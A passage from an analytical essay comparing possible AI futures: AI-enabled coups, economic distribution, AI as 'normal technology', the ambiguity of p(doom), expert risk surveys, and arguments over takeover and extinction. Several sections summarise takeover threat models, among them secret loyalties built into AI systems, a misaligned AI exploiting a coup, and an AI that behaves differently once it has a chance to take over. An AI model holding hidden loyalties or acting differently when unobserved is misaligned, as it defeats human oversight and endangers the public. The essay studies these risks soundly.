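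In the extreme case, a small group uses that control to take over a country. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson and colleagues for the research organization Forethought, argues that AI could make this easier. A coup has always needed the cooperation of many people, who could stop it if enough of them refused, but AI systems that can plan, hack, administer and fight would make most of those people unnecessary. The report identifies three dangers: officials might deploy AI systems that are loyal to a leader rather than to the law, someone might build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve the public, or a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable models. It considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the most likely plotters, and it includes established democracies among the countries at risk.

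A plot of this kind can succeed without defeating a whole army. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough because they persuaded other forces to stay out. The Mythos post adds that hacking at a decisive moment could have a similar effect, so a plot would need fewer conspirators.

No one has staged such a coup, so the evidence concerns its preconditions. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes the US Department of War's push to adopt AI rapidly across its workforce, including plans to run commercial models such as Grok on classified networks. Giving staff a chatbot is far from building an automated army that obeys one person. But Davidson and colleagues worry about hasty adoption, because secret loyalties in AI systems would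 be hard to detect even with careful testing.

Power can also become concentrated without a coup. In Hadshar's scenario, a fictional company called Apex AI gains seats on a government council in charge of AI and supplies the council's security systems and advisers. By 2035 its executives could seize control but have no need to, because their systems draft the proposals, evaluate the options and filter what everyone else hears. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar mechanism, but theirs leaves nobody in power instead of a few people.

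nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, tried to rank the routes. If superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend, nonplus puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. Most of that risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader come to about 8%, mainly because the company would have to get past its own government. These are largely gut estimates, as nonplus admits, and the ranking is more useful than the total. It suggests that someone who watches only the AI companies is watching the smaller part of the problem.

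Some people who worry about AI takeover think a human dictatorship might be less bad. They reason that a single AI project would have no rivals to race against, and that a dictator whose AI had handed over a country and then obeyed would have good evidence that alignment worked. One reply, in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, is that the attempt itself would be dangerous. Plotters would have to let AI systems use force while excluding the people who could have checked those systems, which would give a misaligned AI its best opportunity to take over. This seems right about the attempt, but it doesn't show what would follow a successful coup.

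A second objection is that concentrated power often gets corrected. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that concentration alone doesn't establish catastrophe, and that anyone predicting one must explain why courts, rivals and voters would fail to disperse that power. Hadshar argues that strikes and uprisings lose their force once machines do the work and the fighting. Death has also ended many dictatorships, but an AI government could go on applying a dead ruler's values. These points answer the objection for a fully automated world, but not for the years before it, when people could still withhold their labor.

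AI might also strengthen the correction. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that citizens could use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their earlier statements. This would help only if the agents' makers weren't trying to gain power. Page divides his own essay into two scenarios, one good and one bad.

The usual two outcomes leave out AI-enabled dictatorship because they treat humanity as a single party whose opponent is AI. In such a dictatorship, the technology works as its owners intended and humanity survives, so it counts as a good outcome. Wealth is a poor way to detect it, since Hadshar grants that ordinary people under such a regime could live better than today's richest if the rulers allowed it. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* starts instead from the sociologist Max Weber's idea of power as the probability of getting one's way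 despite resistance. Detecting the outcome by that definition means checking whether anyone else can still refuse the rulers.

### Mixed outcomes

Even without a dictator or a disaster, AI can make a country richer but leave some of its people worse off. Or it can raise everyone's pay but reduce workers' share of total income. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) uses a model to show how this second outcome can happen.

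In the model, firms produce goods with ordinary capital (buildings and machines), human labor and AI. A number called σ measures how easily firms can swap AI for labor. Another, α, is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital. AI's share of what labor and AI earn together is s. For a small percentage increase in the amount of AI, with everything else held fixed, the model implies:

% change in labor's share of income ≈ −(1 − 1/σ) × s × % increase in AI

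% change in wages ≈ (1/σ − α) × s × % increase in AI

When σ is above 1, more AI reduces labor's share of income. It still raises wages as long as σ is below 1/α, which is 3 if ordinary capital takes a third of income. Between 1 and 3, then, workers earn more but receive a smaller share, and above 3 their wages fall too. In the paper's worked case, σ is 2 and s is about 0.21. Ten percent more AI then cuts labor's share by about 1% and, with α at one third, raises wages by about 0.3%, while the owners of AI gain more.

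This is theory, and nobody knows what σ will be for the AI of 2030. The model also has only one kind of worker, so it can't show a translator losing a job while a nurse gets a raise. It is useful because it shows that "will AI raise wages?" and "will workers get their share?" can have opposite answers in the same economy.

Labor data show that such splits are ordinary. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* describes a gap since the 1970s between what American workers produce and what they earn. It attributes labor's falling share of income first to globalization and automation, and later to the rise of a few dominant firms. Nearly all of this happened before generative AI, so it isn't evidence of AI's effects, but it is a reason to doubt that the gains from higher output will reach everyone automatically.

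A single product can also help some users and harm others. Sharma and colleagues found much more potential for disempowerment in conversations about relationships, lifestyle, health and wellness than in technical work. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and those conversations generally had higher rates of problems. The same product that helps one person debug a program may confirm the belief of someone having a breakdown that the neighbors are plotting. Just under one conversation in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorted beliefs, which would be several hundred in a million. The study didn't measure how much good the other conversations did, so it can't show whether the product helps more than it hurts, but it suggests that the people at greatest risk are unlikely to be the ones who benefit most.

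Economists' standard answer to worries about distribution is that if total gains exceed total losses, the winners can compensate the losers and still come out ahead. But somebody has to make them do it. A national government might use taxes, but no government has that power across borders. This is why *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay mainly about other matters, warns of a disaster for the developing world even if rich countries invent new work for their own citizens. Kulveit and colleagues would add that the taxing government must still have a reason to care about the losers.

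Both of the usual futures describe what happens to humanity as a whole, so they leave out outcomes that differ from person to person. Calling an outcome "mixed" is not very informative by itself, since nearly every important technology has hurt someone. A useful description has to specify who gains, who loses, roughly how much, and whether the losers receive any compensation.

### Slow change, limited by institutions

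In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the assumption, common to utopians and pessimists, that very capable AI will quickly remake the world. They see AI instead as a "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet. They later conceded that the word is confusing, since they use it for technologies that can transform a society, though over decades and with people in charge.

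The essay separates steps that public debate tends to merge. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms adopt them, and organizations then rearrange their work around them. Different things limit how fast each step can happen. A new model can reach millions of people in a day, but a hospital needs years to change how it treats patients. The essay cites a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI. Because most of them used it rarely, it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now old and surely too low, but the gap between trying a tool and reorganizing work around it is still the right thing to measure.

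In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reduced their thesis to a claim about cause and effect. AI does good or harm when someone deploys it. Many steps lie between a more capable model and a changed society, and people can intervene at each one. Many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, in laws, budgets and physical processes, so an AI doesn't remove them by rewriting its own code.

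*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) charts this view. The vertical axis runs from dismissing AI's potential to transform society to taking it seriously. The horizontal axis runs from dismissing bottlenecks, which are whatever slows AI's effects once the technology exists, to taking them seriously. People in the top left take the potential seriously but not the bottlenecks. They include many AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing the technology as the main way to stay safe. People in the bottom right treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues find almost no one in the top right, the quadrant for people who take both seriously.

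In an example from Kapoor and colleagues, an enthusiast predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease. A skeptic answers that drugs have to go through clinical trials, which take years however quickly AI designs the molecule. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the skeptic, but they also ask whether testing could be faster without becoming less safe, a question neither the enthusiast nor the skeptic had reason to raise.

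The chart appeared in an announcement of their new research organization, STABL, and it puts STABL in the best corner. It is still useful because it groups people who expect utopia with people who expect extinction. Both often expect superintelligence to sweep institutions aside, so the usual debate would take place mostly inside one quadrant.

The sharpest reply is that slow adoption reflects how institutions behave and reveals little about the technology itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labor market in 2035, but argues that they chose the wrong comparison. Earlier machines helped people think or saved them effort, while AI does the thinking, so the history of electricity may be a poor guide. The essay uses chess as a warning. For years after computers beat the world champion, people took comfort in the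 fact that a human working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but around 2013 the human stopped adding anything. The essay also notes that AI already writes most of the code for some AI products, which casts doubt on the 2025 claim that building applications would stay stubbornly manual.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor attributed machines' advantage in chess largely to speed, and they argued that in many other fields chance limits what anyone can achieve. Their critic replies that predicting the shape of proteins wasn't a matter of speed either, and that AI went far beyond the level at which people had stalled. On raw ability, the critic has the stronger argument. But the normal-technology thesis can hold even if AI surpasses human ability, as long as delays outside the AI persist, such as the clinical trials that even an excellent new drug must go through.

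This dispute and the argument about gradual disempowerment both depend on whether those delays persist. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to keep people in control and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on human oversight to lose to companies that don't. The answer may differ by field, because a drug regulator can make every firm wait equally, but nobody can impose the same wait on two rival armies.

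Kapoor and colleagues have also changed their position somewhat since 2025. In the first essay, they called the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. In the 2026 piece, they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They also report that expert reviewers firmly rejected papers produced by AI agents, and describe a widening gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, which is sensible because such results can go out of date within months.

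This future would probably count as slow progress in the working list if judged early. Decades later, the same events could count as broad benefit, or as a mixed outcome with the kind of inequality that Narayanan and Kapoor expect from a normal technology.

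## Giving each outcome a probability

When people put a number on AI's future, they usually estimate the probability of just one outcome. They call this number p(doom), short for "probability of doom". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes it as a best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%, and Elon Musk has said about 20%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These people disagree, and they may also be answering different questions.

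### What p(doom) leaves unstated

Some people use "doom" only for human extinction, while others, Scribner notes, include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Someone who gives extinction a 3% chance, and a permanent loss of control that humanity survives another 12%, could honestly report a p(doom) of either 3% or 15%.

The probability also depends on the time limit. Common Dreams reported Hubinger's figure of more than 10% with its ten-year limit, but many people give a p(doom) without one. A constant risk of 1% a year comes to about 10% over a decade and about 53% over 75 years, so the same belief can sound moderate or dire depending on the period.

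A p(doom) may also assume that someone builds very advanced AI, or it may allow for the chance that nobody does. If doom can come only from such AI, the two figures are related like this:

P(doom) = P(someone builds it) × P(doom, if someone builds it)

Someone who sees a 50% chance that the AI is built, and a 20% chance of doom if it is, has a p(doom) of 10%. Another person with the same beliefs who answers as if the AI will certainly be built will say 20%.

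*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that adapted a question from an earlier survey of AI researchers about the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The researchers' median answer was 5%, while the Harvard audience's median before the event was in the 40–60% range. Several differences between the surveys may have contributed to this gap. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend, picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and answered more than two years later. Its version of the question also added a condition about "unimpeded" AI. Self-selection probably explains a large part of the gap, but nobody can say how large.

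Even a carefully defined probability may reflect little more than a feeling. Geoffrey Hinton, whose figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". His guess still shows that he isn't confident AI will be safe, but it's too rough to support an argument about whether the true figure is 10% or 15%.

### Two forecasters who agree on extinction

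Suppose two forecasters, Ruth and Omar, each give human extinction a 10% chance by 2050. Both people and their numbers are invented, and the zeros keep the arithmetic easy.

| Outcome in 2050 | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 10% | 10% |
| Broad benefit | 90% | 0% |
| Mixed outcome | 0% | 40% |
| Gradual disempowerment | 0% | 30% |
| Misuse, with survivors | 0% | 20% |

Ruth and Omar both give extinction a 10% probability, but they divide the other 90% differently. A reporter who asked only about extinction would write that they agree. If the reporter also counted permanent disempowerment as doom, Ruth's p(doom) would stay at 10% and Omar's would rise to 40%.

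They would also respond differently to good news. If engineers found a way to rule out extinction, and each forecaster spread the freed 10% proportionally over the remaining outcomes, Ruth would be certain of broad benefit. Omar would still put about 56% on disempowerment or misuse, since (30 + 20) / 90 ≈ 0.56.

Averaging the two columns doesn't help. The result, 45% for broad benefit and 20% for mixed outcomes, looks like a moderate forecast, but neither Ruth nor Omar holds that view.

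### How to ask for the whole distribution

We could distinguish Ruth's view from Omar's by asking, "Suppose that by 2035 AI can do any work people do at a computer, at least as well and as cheaply. Which of these outcomes will best describe the world at the end of 2050? Give each one a percentage, so that they total 100."

The outcomes can't overlap and have to cover every possibility, so the working list of seven needs two changes. Extinction needs its own line, with the other outcomes limited to futures that have survivors. The list also needs a line for "something else", because respondents may expect a future that the list's author didn't think of.

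Definitions can be unclear even in surveys of specialists. A 2021 survey asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and to divide the probability among several scenarios. This improved on a single p(doom) because it showed which catastrophes people had in mind. But the definition covered any catastrophe that different decisions about AI could have prevented, so it included disasters from using AI too little as well as too much. One of the survey's designers later agreed that the instructions should have made this clear. The format also covers only the catastrophic part of the future, so Ruth and Omar could have given identical answers.

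The question fixes a date and a condition. Whoever asks it should also ask how likely the condition is. Otherwise, a respondent who thinks the 2035 assumption is absurd will seem to have endorsed it. Asking the question again with an assumption of slower progress shows how much of a respondent's worry depends on the speed of progress.

People are bad at expressing very small probabilities. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower among people who first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and who answered in the form "1 in X". This is only one result, and nobody knows which answers were better, but it is a good reason to try two formats on separate groups and publish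 both sets of results.

Finally, the results should show how much respondents differ. Take five invented answers to a question about extinction: 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%. A reader given only those two figures wouldn't know that one person ruled out extinction and another thought it more likely than not. Forecasts of dates need more processing. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts first fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgment calls.

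### The survey of 2,778 AI researchers

The best-known attempt to get such distributions from experts is now three years old. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Respondents were to suppose that machines would at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a page by the group that ran the survey, summarizes 2,704 answers:

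| Long-run effect on humanity | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as people flourishing far more than before | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 9% | 5% |

The means add up to 100%, but the medians add up to only 75%. Each median can come from a different respondent, so the median column isn't a typical researcher's forecast, or anyone else's.

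Individual answers are more informative. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. About 64% of respondents gave both extremes some probability. AI Impacts concluded that there were few confident optimists or pessimists, which is evidence against dividing experts into two camps. But the survey's categories grade futures from good to bad without describing them, so "on balance bad" could mean mass unemployment to one respondent and dictatorship to another.

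Respondents also got one of three direct questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question about AI advances in general had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The version that added "within the next 100 years" had the same median and a mean of 14.4%. The version about humans being unable to control AI had a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%.

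That last result makes no sense as a forecast. Losing control of AI is only one way for AI to cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction by any route. Different people answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves, but the groups were large and random enough that chance probably doesn't explain the result. Naming a mechanism in the question may make the outcome easier to imagine.

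The five-way question provides similar evidence. It was conditional on the powerful machines existing, and "extremely bad" is arguably at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment, so that outcome's average probability ought to have been higher. The average was 9%, well below the 14% to 19% from the direct questions. People may have given the worst outcome a lower probability because they also had to assign probabilities to four others. Grace and colleagues didn't design the survey to test this, and the questions differ in other ways, so this explanation remains a guess.

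#### One number in the headlines

News coverage left out most of this. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in early January 2024 were variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The 5% was a median, so half the respondents had given that much or more, and the outcome included severe disempowerment as well as extinction. News outlets could have reported just as accurately that most researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

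*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, describes the 14.4% mean as an "extinction risk", leaving out disempowerment as journalists did. A reader who saw both this mean and the median might think that researchers had nearly tripled their estimate, but both figures come from the same survey.

Katja Grace, who led the survey, concedes in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* that simplifying the results to "risk of extinction" can mislead. Some respondents wrote in about other catastrophes, and she sees some evidence that they gave literal extinction only a small share of the probability.

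#### The critics and the replies

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from an "existential-risk perspective", and he objected to having to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. That objection is fair for the five-way question, but the direct questions about extinction, which produced the 5% headlines, did not require that assumption.

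Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and regretted it, because it invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. This seems the most useful criticism, since describing the outcomes better would largely address it. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face noted that the survey left out conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply than busy senior ones. Others were suspicious of AI Impacts' funding, some of which came from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that worries a great deal about AI.

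Grace replied in the magazine that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. She defends the survey better in her FAQ, where she notes that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people left in protest. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. On Mitchell's point about seniority, AI Impacts found that 56% of participants with more than 10,000 citations gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, against 58% of all participants.

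Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, so the results could be biased in ways that checks on the participants can't rule out. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' summary of the results calculated that if worried researchers had been three times as likely as others to respond, the true share giving at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similar would be about 20%, not the reported 40%. The reader thought a threefold effect was implausibly large, and even 20% would be a sizable minority.

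Dietterich's deeper complaint was that most respondents weren't doing a careful risk analysis. Grace doesn't claim that they were. She calls the answers rough estimates, and argues that they disprove the once common belief that nobody working in AI is worried. The survey supports that conclusion, but it can't show that the risk is 5%.

The paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in October 2025. In it, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared their results with a 2022 study in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. AI Impacts ran a newer wave of its own survey in 2024. The results were "coming soon", according to the FAQ, and a reader later reminded Grace of this promise in a comment.

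### Why experts differ

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) studied the beliefs behind experts' probability estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading machine learning conference. The 111 who took part rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

People who expected AI to remain a tool without goals also tended to think they could switch it off and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. Those who expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to take those risks more seriously. People familiar with safety research also tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of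 the rest.

Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research, but the cause could also run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about safety. The correlations are also modest. For example, the one between knowing another safety term and rejecting the claim that people overstate catastrophic risk was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. When Field gave participants short texts, including one by a prominent researcher who fears misaligned AI, their opinions hardly changed.

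The sample is small and partly self-selected. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship program that supported the study. Despite the study's title, its nine statements measured agreement rather than probability, so the study can't show how much of the gap between Yampolskiy and LeCun these beliefs explain. The two clusters of beliefs also don't mean that participants form two camps, since 77% of them agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

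### The forecasts of 2026

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose, from 24 kinds of AI risk, the three that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by only 27% of the experts, followed by centralization of power at 24%. Experts also estimated the likelihood of catastrophic harm from risks in their own field. According to Scribner's chart of the results, the estimates were 21% for cyberattacks and weapons and 13% for false information. These estimates can't be added up, because several of the harms could happen together and different experts rated each one.

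The Forecasting Research Institute set a far higher bar for catastrophe. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, its panel answered questions in May and June 2026 about an event, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. That would be over 800 million people. The institute asked separately about a world in which AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans. The median expert answered:

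| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

This is much more informative than a p(doom), since it specifies a death toll, three dates and two conditions. The same expert can truthfully be quoted as saying 0.08% or 10%.

The estimates are higher when the threshold for harm is lower. For an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. If progress is rapid, the median expert also sees a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies turn authoritarian by 2040, a harm that needn't kill anyone. An estimate of extinction risk wouldn't show any of these probabilities.

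A few weeks earlier, the panel had produced something closer to a full distribution. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts divided their probability among levels of impact AI might have by 2040. On average they gave 35% to an impact like that of electricity, 24% to one like that of agriculture, and 11% to one comparable to the rise of humans, which leaves 30% for anything smaller. In a separate question, 57.5% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive. Because the institute asked about size and direction separately, the published figures don't show how much probability experts give to an impact that is both enormous and bad.

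A forecast can be misquoted as a probability when it measures something else. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's first report on the panel, said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But the panelists had predicted what share of their colleagues would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario was the closest match to what had happened. Someone who is sure that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. After readers objected, the institute reworded its report.

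Forecasts about 2050 can't be checked yet, but some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts can already be compared with results. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model was measured at just over three hours while the survey was still open. If the panel tends to underestimate the pace of progress, the rapid row of the table deserves more weight than the panel would give it, and the overall chance of catastrophe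 rises even if every number in the table is right.

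## Deciding when two outcomes are enough

Asking for the probability of every outcome takes time, and someone making a single decision may not need them all. Two outcomes are enough if the futures grouped under each are about equally good or bad. Some serious writers think this is true of superintelligence.

### The case for two outcomes

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) divides the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* into four claims that must all be true: present methods can produce superintelligence, its goals won't include human survival, it can overpower any attempt to control it, and the first lethal failure is final.

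Bensinger and colleagues support the first claim with the example of Go. Within a year, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best, so they see little reason for AI progress to stop at human level.

The second claim follows from how developers make AI. They adjust billions of numbers until its answers are good, without writing its goals or knowing what drives they have created. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) retells the book's comparison with evolution, which favored people who liked sweet food because it was rich in energy. Once people could make their own food, they invented sucralose, which is sweet but has no nutritional value. An AI that had learned to earn human approval might, with enough power, find a similar substitute, such as drugging people so that they express happiness.

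An AI with the wrong goals could be dangerous without hating anyone, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and nobody able to interfere. Bensinger and colleagues imagine an AI at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people, doing about two hundred years of work a week. Nobody can say how such an AI would win, but nobody can predict a top chess program's moves either, and the program still beats every human.

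The last claim is that engineers improve AI by letting it fail and trying again, which they can't do after an extinction. They also can't fully test for a takeover beforehand, because an AI with no chance of taking over may behave differently from one that has a chance.

This leaves little room for a partly good result. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, by Yudkowsky and Soares on the book's website, argues that an AI that acts nice 95% of the time isn't therefore 95% nice. They imagine a superintelligence that shares every human value except the love of novelty, and so repeats the same "best" day forever. They don't expect this to happen, but they use it to illustrate how one missing value could spoil the rest.

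Unlike most disasters, extinction also leaves nobody alive to recover from it. Barrett and colleagues note that a country could sign a treaty against superintelligence and later withdraw. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, signing too early would therefore do much less harm than signing too late.

And some decisions have only two answers, such as whether to permit a system. If there are also only two outcomes, one probability is enough to decide. Suppose that, compared with a ban, permission brings a gain of 1 if people survive and a loss of 9 if they don't. With p as the chance of extinction, permission is worthwhile only if:

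(1 − p) × 1 > p × 9, so p < 10%

A yes-or-no decision can involve more than two possible outcomes. A drug regulator either approves or refuses a medicine, but still looks at every side effect. Barrett and colleagues make a similar point about the treaty, which a country can only sign or not sign. They argue that presenting it only as a way to stop superintelligence hides catastrophes that weaker systems could cause through human malice or the erosion of institutions.

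### Would anyone survive a takeover?

Because all four claims have to hold, small doubts about each add up. Research leaders at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't step in aggressively. For the combined chance to reach 90%, each claim has to be about 97% likely, on average, given the ones before it. If each were 80% likely, the combined chance would be about 41%, which would still be an extraordinary danger but would make other outcomes much more likely.

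A review in Lawfare calls the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Collier, a critic of the book, takes up the third question in the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, arguing that the book's scenario needs a radical break between the first dangerous AI and everything before it. Otherwise, people would learn something about how to control it from weaker systems. Collier acknowledges that Yudkowsky and Soares believe their argument works without such a break.

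Some people might survive an AI takeover. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, the chance of literal extinction is about 25%, and he expects about half of all people to die. He estimates that keeping humans alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually control, so even a very faint wish to keep them alive might be enough.

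Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* that an AI wouldn't necessarily keep people alive just because it easily could. Eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts to stay alive, which is very little for an AI that can harvest stars. But hardly anyone feeds sugar to the nearest anthill, even though people could easily spare enough.

Greenblatt agrees that AIs with no motive to keep people alive would end up killing them, so the disagreement is about how likely AIs are to have even a small motive. He puts the probability at about 85%, while a commenter on his post puts it at 10–15% at most. Neither has much evidence. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, partly because people would fight back.

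*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives a stronger reason to distinguish takeover from extinction. People live in many places and in very different circumstances, so an argument that AI would cause extinction has to explain why none of them would manage to adapt, not only how AI could defeat governments.

Greenblatt himself doubts that the difference should change much about what people do now, because any survivors would be disempowered and the long-run future would probably be far worse. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a gentler version, in which humanity survives, possibly in great comfort, but never gets more than a limited share of resources. This intermediate state has no obvious reason to end.

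### Would a middling future last?

Philosophers have an argument for using two outcomes that applies beyond AI. Nick Bostrom, who did much to establish existential risk as a subject, proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok: people who want to do the most good for everyone should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He added that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by Forethought, calls this condition Dichotomy and rejects it after considering three arguments in its favor.

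The first argument is that any society above some threshold will drift toward the best possible society. But an immortal dictator might learn what is right and not care, or might deliberately avoid finding out.

Another argument is that there is a limit to how good a future can be, and many decent futures would come close to it. But there doesn't seem to be a similar limit to how bad a future can be. Ten times as many people in torment seems about ten times as bad, so the bad futures could still differ enormously from one another.

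Finally, the best use of resources might be so much better than any other that all the others are nearly worthless by comparison. *Beyond Existential Risk* takes no position on this, but points out that different groups may divide up the available resources, in space as well as on Earth. If some use their share well and others badly, the total value could fall anywhere between worthless and ideal. This is probably the best reply, because it assumes only that no single group ends up in charge of everything.

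A defender of Maxipok could argue instead that every outcome short of extinction fades in time, as past dictatorships have. But an AI that enforced a constitution could check copies of itself against the original, so the rules might never drift. *Beyond Existential Risk* says that a permanent arrangement of values, institutions or power is at least as likely this century as extinction. If so, irreversibility is a reason to worry about lasting dictatorship and disempowerment as well as extinction. In an exchange in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill expects humanity to spoil the future even if alignment goes well.

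*Beyond Existential Risk* also describes a case in which following Maxipok leads to the worse choice. In the example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its authoritarian control would make the future 5% worse for as long as civilization lasted. Under Maxipok, we should accept the government because it prevents extinction. But if the freer future is worth 100 and extinction 0, refusing is worth 99 on average and accepting is worth 95.

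### A test for merging outcomes

Maxipok fails in that case because the government changes how good survival is, as well as how likely. The general rule comes from the way to calculate a policy's expected value after sorting outcomes into groups:

expected value = sum over all groups of (probability of the group × average value within it)

Merging outcomes into groups doesn't change how policies rank if, within each group, either the outcomes have equal value or no policy changes their relative probabilities. In both cases, each group's average value is the same under every policy, so policies differ only in how likely they make each group.

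Two ways for everyone to die can usually be grouped together under the first condition. A safety rule would meet the second if it halved the risk of extinction without changing the relative likelihood of the futures in which people survive. A small breach of both conditions may not change the ranking, but nobody can be sure without examining the outcomes within each group.

How outcomes are grouped also depends on whose values are used. Two people can agree on every probability and still group outcomes differently, and the public rejects some futures that the people who proposed them consider good.

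### Two policies

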